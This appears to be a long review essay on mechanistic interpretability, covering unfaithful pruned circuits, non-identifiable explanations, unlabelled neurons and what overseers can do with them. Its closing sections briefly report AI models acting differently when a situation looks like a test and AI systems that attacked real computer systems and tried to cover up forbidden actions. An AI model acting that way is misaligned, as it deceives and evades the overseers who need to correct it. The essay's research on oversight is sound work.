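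Both could be right, since Lasy and colleagues looked at the features that lead the router to choose an expert, and Zhuo and colleagues looked at the features that the expert then produces. An expert might receive very different tokens and do related things with them. But Zhuo and colleagues used autoencoders with more than a million features per layer, so each expert is a main contributor to thousands of features. They illustrate the themes with clouds of the most frequent words, where scattered unrelated features would be hard to see. The two studies also used different models. Counting clusters among the features that an expert receives and among those it produces, in the same layer of the same model, would show whether the features in each bundle are unrelated.

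## Is the part that was found the part the network uses?

An expert in a mixture-of-experts model runs in the full network, because the router sends tokens to it. A circuit found by pruning runs on its own only after a search has removed the rest of the network, so the full network may never do the task that way.

Choosing which parts of a network to remove is a kind of training, so the circuit that remains can do something the full network doesn't, even though no weight has changed. Suppose five pieces of a network add +4, −6, +3, −2 and +1 to the score for some word. The total is 0, so the full network neither favours nor avoids the word. A search that keeps only the +4 and the +3 produces a circuit with a score of 7, which strongly favours the word.

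### Masks over random weights

Masks can even enable untrained networks to perform tasks. *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (2019) started with untrained networks that recognised handwritten digits 10% of the time, the same as guessing. The researchers trained the networks to find which weights ended up large without changing sign, then went back to the untrained versions and kept only those weights, at their original random values. Accuracy rose to 80% on the digits and to 24% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) reports that learning the mask directly raised the CIFAR-10 figure to 65.4%. Its own masks over random weights matched the performance of a full network. *Supermasks in Superposition* (2020) used masks to learn thousands of tasks one after another. Since the weights are random, these networks' ability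 to perform a task must come from the choice of which weights to keep.

Drori (2026) cites such results in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, and the comments on the post debate whether they undermine circuits. One commenter saw them as another case of the lottery ticket hypothesis. The commenter argued that a search through enough randomly shaped pieces of metal will eventually find a usable screw, but that this doesn't prove that looking at a screw reveals nothing about its purpose. Someone replied that lottery tickets still need training after they are selected, while the masked random networks work immediately, and the commenter conceded the point.

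The objection still partly holds. Masks can work on random weights, so good performance is only weak evidence that a circuit in a trained network isn't an artefact of the search, though this doesn't show that such circuits are artefacts. Béna and Goodman's comparison with random networks helps but doesn't settle the matter, because a trained network contains many more useful pieces than a random one, and a search can combine them in ways the network never does.

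### Pruning that invents a solution

Drori repeated Gao and colleagues' work on weight-sparse transformers, using two-layer models trained on simple stories. The sparse models usually had smaller circuits than a dense one, as in the original study, and the circuits looked interpretable. Drori then checked whether these circuits matched what the full models do.

One task was to complete sentences such as "when leo ran to the beach," with "he" or "she". Drori also made a nonsense version, in which the right answer was "is" after a boy's name and "when" after a girl's. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that solved the nonsense task with a loss below 0.05, equivalent to giving the right word a probability of about 95%. The ordinary task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss. This difference is somewhat reassuring, because it suggests that pruning had to construct more of the circuit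 for the nonsense task. But since pruning can find a 30-node circuit even for a nonsense task, finding one of that size for a real task would prove little about how this model does the task.

A circuit for the ordinary task left out a step that the full model performs, in which an attention head attends strongly from the last token to the name. The circuit contains none of the query or key nodes that would direct this attention, so its head attends equally to every token. The circuit still gets the right answer because the nodes that supply the information the head moves are strongly active on names and almost inactive elsewhere. In a ten-token sentence, the name gets a tenth of the attention, but the other nine tokens contribute almost nothing. Anyone who read this circuit would conclude that the model doesn't need to locate the name.

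Some nodes also had different meanings in the pruned and original models. One node was negative on female names in the pruned model but positive on male names in the original. Another distinguished questions from statements in the pruned model, but in the original its activation at the end of a sentence didn't predict whether the sentence was a question. Labels for these nodes based on the pruned model would be wrong for the original.

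The most worrying result came from sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the pronoun must match the first name. Every sentence Drori used for pruning had one male and one female name, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. These rules give different pronouns only when both names have the same gender. With Rita and Mia, matching the first name gives "her", while choosing the opposite gender to the second gives "him".

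Drori pruned one model 100 times, changing the initial mask and the order of the data, and 77 runs reached the required loss. On same-gender sentences, many of those 77 circuits gave the right pronoun a probability close to zero, as the second-name rule would. The full model was right on 81% of these sentences, so it can't have been relying mainly on that rule. The loss didn't distinguish these circuits from the others, because both kinds did well on the sentences used for pruning.

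### The layer-normalisation loophole

Small circuits can also benefit from layer normalisation, a standard step in transformers that rescales a token's activations to a fixed overall size. The last one comes just before the model scores possible next words. Pruning removes many contributions to the activations, so they are smaller than usual when they reach this step, and it magnifies them more.

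Suppose the activations in the full network have an overall size of 50, and ten nodes each add 1 in the direction that favours the right word. After the activations are rescaled to a size of 1, the strength in that direction is 10/50, or 0.2. A circuit with only one of the ten nodes adds 1, but if its activations have an overall size of 2, the rescaled strength is 1/2, or 0.5, so the single node seems to do better than all ten.

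To close this loophole, Drori ran the full model first, recorded the number it divided by on each input, and made the circuit divide by the same number. In the example, the circuit's strength falls from 0.5 to 1/50, or 0.02, so it would need more nodes to do the task. The real circuits became much larger at a given loss. In the wider of two models, freezing the divisor also made the circuits better at same-gender sentences. In the narrower one it made them worse, which surprised Drori. Luck may partly explain this, because all 100 runs on a model shared one set of search settings. Drori thinks freezing is right in principle but doesn't fully solve the problem.

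### How far the criticism reaches

Drori blames the pruning algorithm and says the results are little evidence about whether weight-sparse training is promising. The results also don't apply directly to the circuits of Gao and colleagues, who held removed nodes at their average activation, whereas Drori set them to zero. Drori chose zero because it usually gave smaller circuits, although one commenter had generally found the opposite. Drori later thought that averages might have given more faithful circuits, but with about 100 nodes for a task as simple as choosing "he" or "she". At least one circuit in the original study passed a demanding test by correctly predicting the full model's mistakes on long lists.

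The faithfulness of these circuits is hard to judge because there is no agreed measure. As one test, Drori ranked nodes by how much removing them hurt the full model and counted how many of the top 20 were in the circuit. Every circuit scored poorly. But many of the missing nodes were active almost everywhere, with no visible pattern. Drori suspects they only provide a steady background signal, in which case a good explanation could leave them out.

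Drori expects attribution graphs to be more faithful, because the usual way of pruning them doesn't directly optimise the final prediction. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* gives a reason to doubt this. It studies the cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the transcoder that researchers use to trace circuits, in a toy logic network whose true circuit is known. This transcoder could rewrite a multi-step calculation as a sum of one-step calculations with the same output, losing the intermediate steps.

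### Formal tests of published circuits

Researchers had already raised doubts about circuits in ordinary models. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) turned three common expectations about circuits into statistical tests in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*.

- **Preserved behaviour:** on a random prompt, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to do better than the other.
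- **Localisation:** after someone removes the circuit, the remaining network's scores should be unrelated to the full model's scores.
- **Minimality:** removing any edge from the circuit should matter more than removing an edge from a random path added to it.

They tested six circuits. The two from networks compiled from known programs did well, as expected. Of the four from trained transformers, a circuit for continuing repeated sequences passed the tests for localisation and minimality, and one for completing the documentation of Python functions passed only minimality. The other two, from GPT-2 Small, were for the task with two names and for choosing a later year, and both failed all three tests. About half the edges in the later-year circuit and a fifth of those in the two-name circuit could be removed without making the circuit reproduce the model's behaviour less accurately.

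A circuit can fail these strict tests without being arbitrary. Both GPT-2 circuits copied the model better than random circuits did, even random ones with 90% of the model's edges. Passing isn't conclusive either, because a circuit passes the first two tests when they detect no problem, and the researchers did not measure how often the tests miss one.

The study also found a flaw in the common practice of judging a circuit by how much damage removing it does. For the two GPT-2 circuits, replacing the circuit's activations with those from an altered prompt did more damage than replacing the entire model's activations in the same way. This did not happen with zero ablation.

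### What counts as removing a connection

In *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024) tested circuits found by ACDC, the method that removes connections one at a time. They ran each circuit with every removed connection set to zero. The circuit for the two-name task gave the right name 51.6% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Circuits for factual questions were right 0.1% of the time.

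They argue that earlier evaluations were too lenient because the replacement values still carried information. In the two-name task, activations from the altered prompt had a similarity of 0.996 to the originals, on a scale where 1 means the same direction, which suggests that replacing one with the other removes little. But similarity is an imperfect guide to what information remains. The two prompts are nearly identical apart from the names, so the small difference between their activations may be what determines the answer.

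Their own method learns masks that set the removed connections to zero. For the two-name task, the resulting circuit kept 2 to 3% of the edges and was right every time. This is a much better circuit by their standard, but Drori also used learned masks with zero ablation and got circuits that performed well while misrepresenting the model. Zero ablation can underrate a circuit that needs a background signal from elsewhere in the network. A high score may also come from the search rather than from how the network works.

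Zero ablation can also make neurons look relevant to a question when they aren't. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, gave a small Qwen model two-option questions about capital cities and selected 12 neurons that seemed to matter. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while doing the same to 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The result held on new questions. But when Yavuz replaced the neurons' activations with those from other capital questions, the answers barely changed. The activations were nearly the same for every question, so the neurons seem to supply a constant the model depends on, and there is no sign that they carry information about a particular city. Zeroing random neurons, the usual control, could not reveal this.

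### Several circuits in one network

Even a perfect test can't identify the right circuit if several circuits pass it. Statisticians call a quantity non-identifiable when the data fit more than one value. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to explanations of neural networks in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could compute this as "either input, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

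The network was small enough for the researchers to test every possible circuit. They found 85 that made no mistakes when run alone. On average, there were about 536 ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates without contradicting their activations. The researchers also started with two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that responded to interventions exactly as each algorithm predicted. They found perfect matches for both algorithms, 159 in total.

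The problem was worse in larger networks. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic functions reduced the number, presumably because the network had less spare capacity. These are all toy networks, but the last layers of a bigger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones contained 3,209 valid circuits.

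When several circuits explain the same behaviour, one response is to prefer the smallest, but Méloux and colleagues ask why a completely different explanation should be rejected because it needs one more node. Another is to accept several explanations if each predicts or controls the network's behaviour. That is reasonable for someone who only wants to change an output, but it leaves open which calculation took place.

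Yavuz found a similar lack of uniqueness in language models with about a billion parameters. Each question required two steps, such as going from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and from Simba to the answer, Scar. When Yavuz replaced the activations of 12 selected neurons with their values from a question about the first step alone, the models usually switched to the intermediate answer, such as Simba. Replacing the activations of random neurons never had this effect. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. For the *Lion King* question, four neurons were enough to switch the answer in one model, seven in another and eight in the third.

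The full group changed the answer in 28 cases across the three models. In 17 of those cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer alone. This was more common when the model was less confident in its original answer, but Yavuz chose the cutoff between more and less confident after seeing some of the data. Showing that a group of neurons changes an answer therefore doesn't show that the model needs that group.

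Networks that perform a task equally well can also use different circuits. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) trained 30 recurrent networks to track whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones. All reached 100% accuracy, but the smallest set that reliably carried the answer contained two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

### Different data, different circuits

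Non-identifiability would remain even with unlimited data, but circuits also change because researchers use a limited sample of prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this by drawing 100 random samples from the same set of prompts, with repeats allowed, and searching for a circuit using each sample. The average overlap between two circuits was 0.56, where 1 means exactly the same edges. Circuits were less stable in a model with a billion parameters than in GPT-2 Small.

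Some of this variation comes from the model itself. Even when the researchers calculated each edge's effect exactly, the effect typically varied between prompts by about half its average size. Fast approximations and the choice of settings added more variation. For the later-year task in one model, combining the scores differently gave a circuit whose overlap with the typical circuit was only 0.09.

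Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, developed a better way to score edges, which made circuits more stable from sample to sample, but the circuits still depended on the wording of the prompts. When they found a circuit for each prompt in a grammar task, the sentence patterns fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but shared almost no edges across groups. The model apparently uses different connections for different phrasings, so there may be no single circuit for the task. Weight-sparse training did not clearly help.

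Circuits with different edges might still do the same thing. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models on a copying task, using sets of prompts that differed in how rare their tokens were. The circuits looked specialised for rare or common tokens. But each worked nearly as well on the other sets, and in all but the smallest model, the edges that appeared for most sets gave at least 99% of the full circuits' performance. Edges that appeared for only one set did nothing on their own and rarely reappeared when the search was repeated. The same tests did detect real differences in small transformers trained to use two different rules.

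*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) varied the analysis instead of the prompts, and its results were less reassuring. It combined published choices of search method, ablation, measure of success and other settings in 15,840 ways, all on GPT-2 Small and the two-name task. Fewer than half produced a usable circuit. The median overlap between those circuits was 4%, and their behaviour agreed hardly more than by chance. The most common conclusion, from 41% of the circuits, was that the model's behaviour on the task depends mainly on early layers and many components. The next, from 28%, was that it depends mainly on late layers and few components. Among circuits of the same size, 27% of pairs still differed in which layers matter most, compared with 38% for random circuits.

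The two studies can both be right. Makou and colleagues used one search method for their main results and checked that each circuit did the task well. Mahale's settings include different definitions of a good circuit, so it is less surprising that the resulting circuits do different things. An overseer who receives a circuit from someone else needs to know which definition that person used.

### Tests that a false circuit would fail

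A commenter on Drori's post who works on parameter decomposition recommends testing circuits as VPD tests its pieces, by keeping the circuit and choosing, randomly or adversarially, which other parts of the network to remove. The nonsense circuit would fail because one permitted choice is to remove nothing, and the full model doesn't continue the sentence with "is". The test also catches circuits that work only because the removed pieces cancel out, and the commenter says it makes freezing layer normalisation unnecessary.

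This test might not catch the second-name rule. If the full model contains a weak pathway for that rule alongside its main one, a circuit made from the weak pathway could pass the test for every combination of removals on opposite-gender sentences. Held-out inputs can expose it only if the two rules give different answers on them. More opposite-gender sentences would not have helped, and someone had to think of trying sentences with two girls or two boys.

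Replacing activations with values from other inputs reveals parts that only supply a constant, such as Yavuz's 12 neurons. When a method selects individual connections between components, it also helps to leave only those connections on during testing. Many evaluations leave on every connection from a selected component, including those the search rejected, and Makou and colleagues found that this can raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

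Repeating the search with different starting points and samples shows whether a circuit is one of many. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap is above 0.8 over at least 100 samples. Makou and colleagues keep only the edges that most runs select. They also run each circuit on every set of prompts, which helps to separate harmless variation from real differences, like those among Drori's 77 circuits. Agreement between runs is weaker evidence than it seems, because repeated searches miss the same things. If all 77 circuits had followed the second-name rule, they would have matched each other but still misrepresented the model.

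## Why might a working part have no short human explanation?

Many parts demonstrably do something, but nobody has found a label for them that passes a test. There are at least five possible explanations, with different implications for whether better methods would help. A small network that adds numbers is a good case for judging them, because its neurons looked meaningless until researchers worked out the mathematics behind them.

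### Addition by rotation

Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock, where 9 o'clock plus 5 hours is 2 o'clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer to do this on a clock with 113 hours (*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, 2023). On that clock, 100 + 50 is 150 − 113, or 37. The network trained on 30% of the possible pairs of numbers and eventually learned to add the others too.

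It does so by turning numbers into angles. For each input number a, it computes the sine and cosine of wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number that sets how often the numbers 0 to 112 wrap around the circle. It then combines the values for the two inputs with an identity from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

A similar identity gives cos(w(a + b − c)) for every possible answer c. The cosine is 1, its highest possible value, when c is the right answer. The network does all this for several values of k, called frequencies, and adds the results. The main network used 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The next table shows the calculation for 100 + 50, with equal weight on each frequency for simplicity.

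| Possible answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 (right) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 38 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 45 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

At k = 14 alone, 45 looks almost exactly as good as 37, which is why the network needs more than one frequency.

For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula with a single frequency explained over 85% of the variation in activation. When Nanda and colleagues replaced those neurons' activations with the formula, the loss rose by only 3% and accuracy didn't change. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output severely hurt performance, while removing everything else reduced the loss by 70%.

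The usual labelling procedure would probably have missed this. Suppose a labeller sees only the seven numbers where the cosine wave for k = 14 is highest: 0, 8, 16, 24, 89, 97 and 105. "Multiples of 8" fits the first four and none of the others. The correct description, cos(2π × 14a/113), is short and exact but has no everyday equivalent.

Other networks use similar mathematics. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometric method in a model that does modular addition with images. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) found single-frequency neurons in networks that do two modular additions at once. Training settings can change the details, and *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes one abstract algorithm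 behind the variants. But these networks are tiny, mathematicians already understood the task, and the original analysis took a lot of manual work.

### More features than parts

The simplest argument is that text has far more topics than a layer has experts, so some experts will handle several topics, however good the labeller is. Superposition creates a similar problem for neurons.

Counting doesn't show that the jobs are unrelated, though, and related jobs could share one label. The argument also depends on superposed specialisation, for which the evidence is mixed.

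A shortage of parts probably explains some failed labels, but it can't explain all of them, because labels can also fail where parts are plentiful. In the adding network, 512 neurons shared five frequencies, and 44 of those neurons used k = 14, yet the neurons were still hard to read. In the *Sparse Transformer* experiment, widening an ordinary language model improved its neuron labels much less than limiting how many neurons could be active at once.

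### Boundaries drawn for other reasons

Training rewards good predictions, and a search for parts usually rewards small parts, but neither rewards boundaries that people would find natural. For example, load balancing can push unrelated topics into one expert, and the penalty for size determines where a circuit ends. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that researchers choose the components they study without regard to what people can grasp.

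Chance also affects what a part does. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained simpler networks with 512 neurons on a clock with 23 hours, which allows 11 frequencies. Each neuron starts with a random mixture of all 11. A frequency grows faster if it starts stronger and if its waves at the neuron's input and output are closer to the right alignment. The leading frequency's advantage grows exponentially until the neuron has only that one. Nothing about addition explains why a particular neuron ended up with frequency 3 instead of 5.

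These neurons are still readable despite the random start, because the same formula describes all of them with different numbers filled in. The jobs neurons do can be simple to describe even when it is arbitrary which neuron does which job.

Parts that match human concepts without being trained to would count against the argument. EMO's experts formed groups for health and politics although nobody gave the model those categories. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games, and *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could accurately predict many human chess concepts from its activations. Some human concepts probably describe real structure in a task, which any good learner would find useful. The chess result is weaker evidence that a network's parts match human concepts, because the researchers chose the concepts before looking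 for them. AlphaZero could contain the information needed to judge king safety without having a separate part for it.

### Roles that depend on other parts

A part may do different things depending on the rest of the network. For example, the meaning of some nodes changed when Drori pruned the network around them. A label that describes such a part in isolation would be wrong or incomplete.

The adding networks contain an exact example. For their theory, He and colleagues use neurons that square their input. Leaving out constants, a neuron's contribution to the score of answer j, when the inputs are x and y, is

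(cos(wx + φ) + cos(wy + φ))² × cos(wj + 2φ).

Here φ is the neuron's phase, which says where its wave starts. Multiplying this out gives

(1 + cos(w(x − y))) × [½ cos(w(x + y − j)) + cos(wj + 2φ) + ½ cos(w(x + y + j) + 4φ)].

Only the first term in the square brackets favours the right answer. The other two are noise, and in a single neuron they can easily outweigh it. But unlike the first term, they depend on the phase φ, so if many neurons share a frequency and their phases are spread evenly around the circle, the noise cancels when the network adds their contributions. The phases in the trained networks were spread this way. He and colleagues compare the result to a majority vote.

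Even a whole group that shares one frequency is unreliable, because the factor multiplying its output is close to zero for some pairs of inputs. Using all 11 frequencies fixes this, although false peaks remain at the answers 2x and 2y, about half as high as the peak at the right answer.

Someone who studied one neuron alone would therefore find that it often pushes the network towards wrong answers. An accurate description would say that the neuron makes a noisy contribution, which is combined with those of other neurons. This supports the argument against labelling parts in isolation, but it also suggests describing the group instead.

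Some parts depend less on their surroundings. EMO's groups of experts kept most of their ability in a subject after researchers removed the other experts. If a part keeps its role after changes like that, context can't explain why it lacks a label.

### Concepts without a word

A part could also track something that people have never named. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for such concepts and tried to teach them to some of the world's best chess players.

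Before AlphaZero moves, it examines many possible continuations. The researchers compared the continuation it preferred with worse ones from the same position. They then searched for a direction v in its activations that satisfied

v · (activations in the preferred line) ≥ v · (activations in the worse line)

at every step. Among the directions that passed, they chose the one whose entries had the smallest total absolute size, which keeps most entries at zero. For some concepts they reversed the inequality, because a plan can also aim to avoid something.

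The next two filters removed most candidates. The first kept only teachable concepts, meaning that examples of the concept could improve an earlier version of AlphaZero that hadn't yet learned it. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second kept only concepts that were easier to reconstruct from activations in AlphaZero's own games than from activations in human games, which removed 27.1% of the remainder. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates were left.

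Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the test. Each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, and then solved new ones. Nobody gave them labels for the concepts. Together they found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before studying its solutions and in 24 of 51 afterwards. The largest individual improvement was from 0 to 5 out of 12, and the smallest was from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two.

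The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. The paper gives a standard error of 0.12, but the standard error calculated from the published counts is at least 0.3. The result is therefore less certain than the paper suggests, though still unlikely to be pure luck. A bigger problem is that no comparison group studied unrelated AlphaZero puzzles. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the players may just have learned to look for stranger moves.

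In a puzzle for one of the concepts, White makes a quiet bishop move that provokes Black into weakening the king's defences. That weakness later makes a queen sacrifice worthwhile for White. Each idea is familiar to strong players, but the combination surprised the grandmaster, who called a similar plan "not natural". The researchers say such concepts are hard to label without oversimplifying them.

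The study is therefore some evidence that a network can contain useful concepts for which people have no good phrase, and that people can learn such concepts from examples. It provides little evidence about concepts that nobody could learn, because the first filter kept only concepts that could be taught to another version of AlphaZero.

### Coining new words

Hewitt and colleagues propose inventing words for machine concepts. When researchers call something a "sentiment neuron", they tend to assume that it matches the human idea of sentiment, and a new word would remind them that it may not. Hewitt and colleagues concede that a longer description in existing words may always be possible, but they argue that long descriptions are hard to reuse and combine, as if one had to describe a house every time one wanted to mention it. On this view, explaining a part takes a long description when there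 is no word for it.

Their method adds a word to a language model's vocabulary and trains only its embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word inside the model. In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues taught a small Gemma model new words for seven kinds of answer, such as short, flattering or wrong ones. On average, using one of these words in a prompt moved the answers 92% of the way from the model's normal behaviour to the training examples.

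The researchers then asked the model what the words meant and tested its descriptions by substituting them for the words in prompts. The descriptions moved the answers 83% of the way on average, but only 32% for a word that made the model overuse "like".

A description can pass a causal test on the model and still mislead a human reader. For example, the model gave "lack" as a synonym for a word that produced one-sentence answers, although people don't use "lack" to mean brevity. Asking the model for "a lack answer" shortened its answers from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and also shortened those of a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

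Nearly all the new words in these experiments stand for behaviour that people chose beforehand. One exception was a word for answers that a Gemma model rated highly. When the prompt asked for extremely good answers in this sense, the average rating was 3.8 out of 5, a modest difference from the 3.2 average when it asked for extremely bad ones. Neither study included a new word for a part that a search had found inside a network.

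### Parts that are hard to find

Perhaps a simple explanation exists, but finding the part it describes would take too much computation. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) examines how hard it is to answer various questions about networks of ordinary neurons. A question is tractable if some algorithm always answers it in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size. For the questions marked intractable below, nobody knows such an algorithm, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

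| Question | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Is there a circuit below a given size that matches the network's output on one input? | Intractable |
| Is there one that matches it on every possible input? | Harder still |
| Is there a small set of neurons whose removal changes the output on one input? | Intractable |
| Does the output survive the removal of any few neurons from a given set? | Intractable, unless the set is small |
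| Which neurons are active on all of these inputs and inactive on all of those? | Tractable |
| Which circuit matches the output on one input and has at least one neuron it can't lose? | Tractable |

The search for small circuits remains intractable even if the network's depth is limited or the circuit only has to be close to the smallest.

The last question in the table is easy because binary search can answer it. The whole network gives the right output and a network with no neurons doesn't, so if one removes the neurons in a fixed order, removing some neuron must break the behaviour. Testing the network with half the neurons gone shows which half of the sequence contains such a break, and repeating this narrows it down to one neuron. A million neurons need only about 20 tests. But the resulting circuit may contain thousands of neurons that do nothing useful. Adolfi and colleagues suggest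 that methods such as ACDC are really solving this easier problem, which would help explain why the circuits these methods find are often too large or unfaithful.

A circuit that is slightly too large can suggest the wrong explanation. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives the example of a toy network that takes two inputs, A and B, and combines the outputs of six nodes with XOR. One node outputs B, two output A, two output A XOR B, and the last always outputs 0. Pairs of identical outputs cancel, so the network always outputs B.

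One circuit consists of an A node and an "A XOR B" node. It always gives the right answer, and removing either node makes it fail, so it seems to contain nothing unnecessary. Someone who found it would describe a calculation in which A cancels out. But the smallest circuit is the single node that outputs B, and its explanation is that the network copies its second input.

Hadad and colleagues also show that some guarantees are possible. Their method removes components one at a time, using software to prove that the circuit stays close to the full network over a continuous range of inputs. It stops when no single component can be removed without breaking that guarantee. The number of checks grows at most with the square of the network's size, but each check can take a lot of computation. They have used the method only on standard image networks from verification research.

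Worst-case hardness means that no efficient method works for every network, but trained networks could be easier than the worst case. Some of the intractable questions can also be translated into a standard logic problem for which existing software often works well in practice. Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far suggests that trained networks don't have a structure that makes these questions easier, but they say this shouldn't stop people from trying to interpret them. Their results concern the difficulty of finding a part, so they don't explain why someone who already has an expert or a neuron can't label it.

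### Poor units and weak labellers

A label may also fail because of the method. Two studies each got better results on the same network by changing only their method. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found more rules that worked for single weights when a stronger language model wrote them, and Saha and colleagues could partly separate two tasks once they removed directions instead of neurons.

These improvements don't show that every part would eventually get a good label, and most of the single weights still failed. But while one good label proves that a part has a short explanation, even a hundred failed attempts don't prove that it has none, because the next might succeed. Proving that no short explanation exists would require an argument that covers every possible explanation.

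### Not yet labelled, not labelled by one phrase, not explicable

"Not yet labelled" is the safest description of most parts that fail a test. It makes no claim about the part itself, and the effect of better labellers suggests it is correct in many cases.

For some parts, the evidence supports the stronger claim that no single phrase can label them. The expert that responds to both bruises and diodes needs a list, the neurons in the adding network need a formula, and AlphaZero's chess concepts seem to need examples. Lists, formulas and examples are all explanations, but a procedure that requires a single sentence would count each of these parts as a failure or give it a misleading label.

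"Not explicable" would mean that no description people could use captures what the part does. None of the five arguments establishes this for any particular part. The closest result is a proof by Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, about whole systems. They call an explanation completely faithful if a program could use it to calculate the system's output probabilities for any input, as precisely as one likes. Apart from small terms, they prove that

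average surprise + length of the explanation ≥ average information in the right answers.

Surprise measures how badly the system predicts the right answers. The information in an answer is the length of the shortest program that produces it from the question. If the answers contain 10,000 bits on average and the system's average surprise is 2,000 bits, a completely faithful explanation needs at least about 8,000 bits. The explanation and a correction for the system's errors are together enough to reconstruct the answer, so their combined length can't be less than that of the shortest program that produces it.

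This limit doesn't apply to the adding network, because a short program produces every right answer. A good general-purpose language model is subject to it when the answers people want contain a lot of information that isn't in the question, so no short explanation can be completely faithful to everything such a model does. But one part of a complex system can still do something simple, and the proof allows a short explanation of that part. It also allows explaining a difficult part approximately, or only on the inputs that matter for some purpose, which is what Suzuki and Wang recommend.

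## What can an overseer do with parts nobody can name?

How much a missing label matters depends on the overseer's task. An overseer, such as a developer's safety team, an outside auditor or a regulator, might want to predict how a model will behave, find the source of a fault, remove an ability, monitor a running system, or approve a new combination of parts. For some of these tasks, the overseer only needs to measure what changes when a part is switched off, while others require an explanation of what the part does.

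### Predicting behaviour

Nobody can test a model in every situation it might encounter. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* says that the company therefore relies on tests in narrower settings, and that a central question is how well the results carry over to unfamiliar ones.

Measurements on an unnamed part have the same limit. Suppose an overseer removes a part, runs the model on 3,000 randomly chosen prompts and sees no failures. The overseer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 prompt in 1,000 causes a failure. This bound holds only for prompts like those in the sample, and if the model answers a million of them a day, it still allows up to about 1,000 failures a day.

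Models may also behave differently when a situation looks like a test. OpenAI studied models that often reason about what a test is meant to measure. To the researchers' surprise, these models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use, so the tests remained useful for comparing models.

An explanation can help predict failures that don't appear in a sample. Understanding the bracket circuit in the sparse Python model let researchers predict mistakes on long lists before they had tried any. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, points out that anticipating unseen problems was one of the original reasons for reverse engineering networks. A one-phrase label rarely helps with that. "Detects nested lists" would have been a fair label for the bracket circuit,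 but it doesn't indicate that the circuit fails on long lists.

### Finding the source of a fault

To locate a fault, an overseer can take a run that went wrong and replace the activations of one part at a time with those from a run that went right. If the fault disappears, that part was involved in it. A developer can then retrain or bypass the part without knowing what it is for.

Crude interventions can be effective. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, describes Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested. Simple steering, which adds a fixed direction to the model's activations, worked better there than more complex methods.

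Investigating a serious incident requires more than finding which part of the network produced the behavior. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports a growing need at Anthropic for forensic investigations, after AI systems attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. These investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted. Tracing an attack to one expert in one layer would not show whether the model thought its target was a simulation or knew it was real, and the two cases need different remedies.

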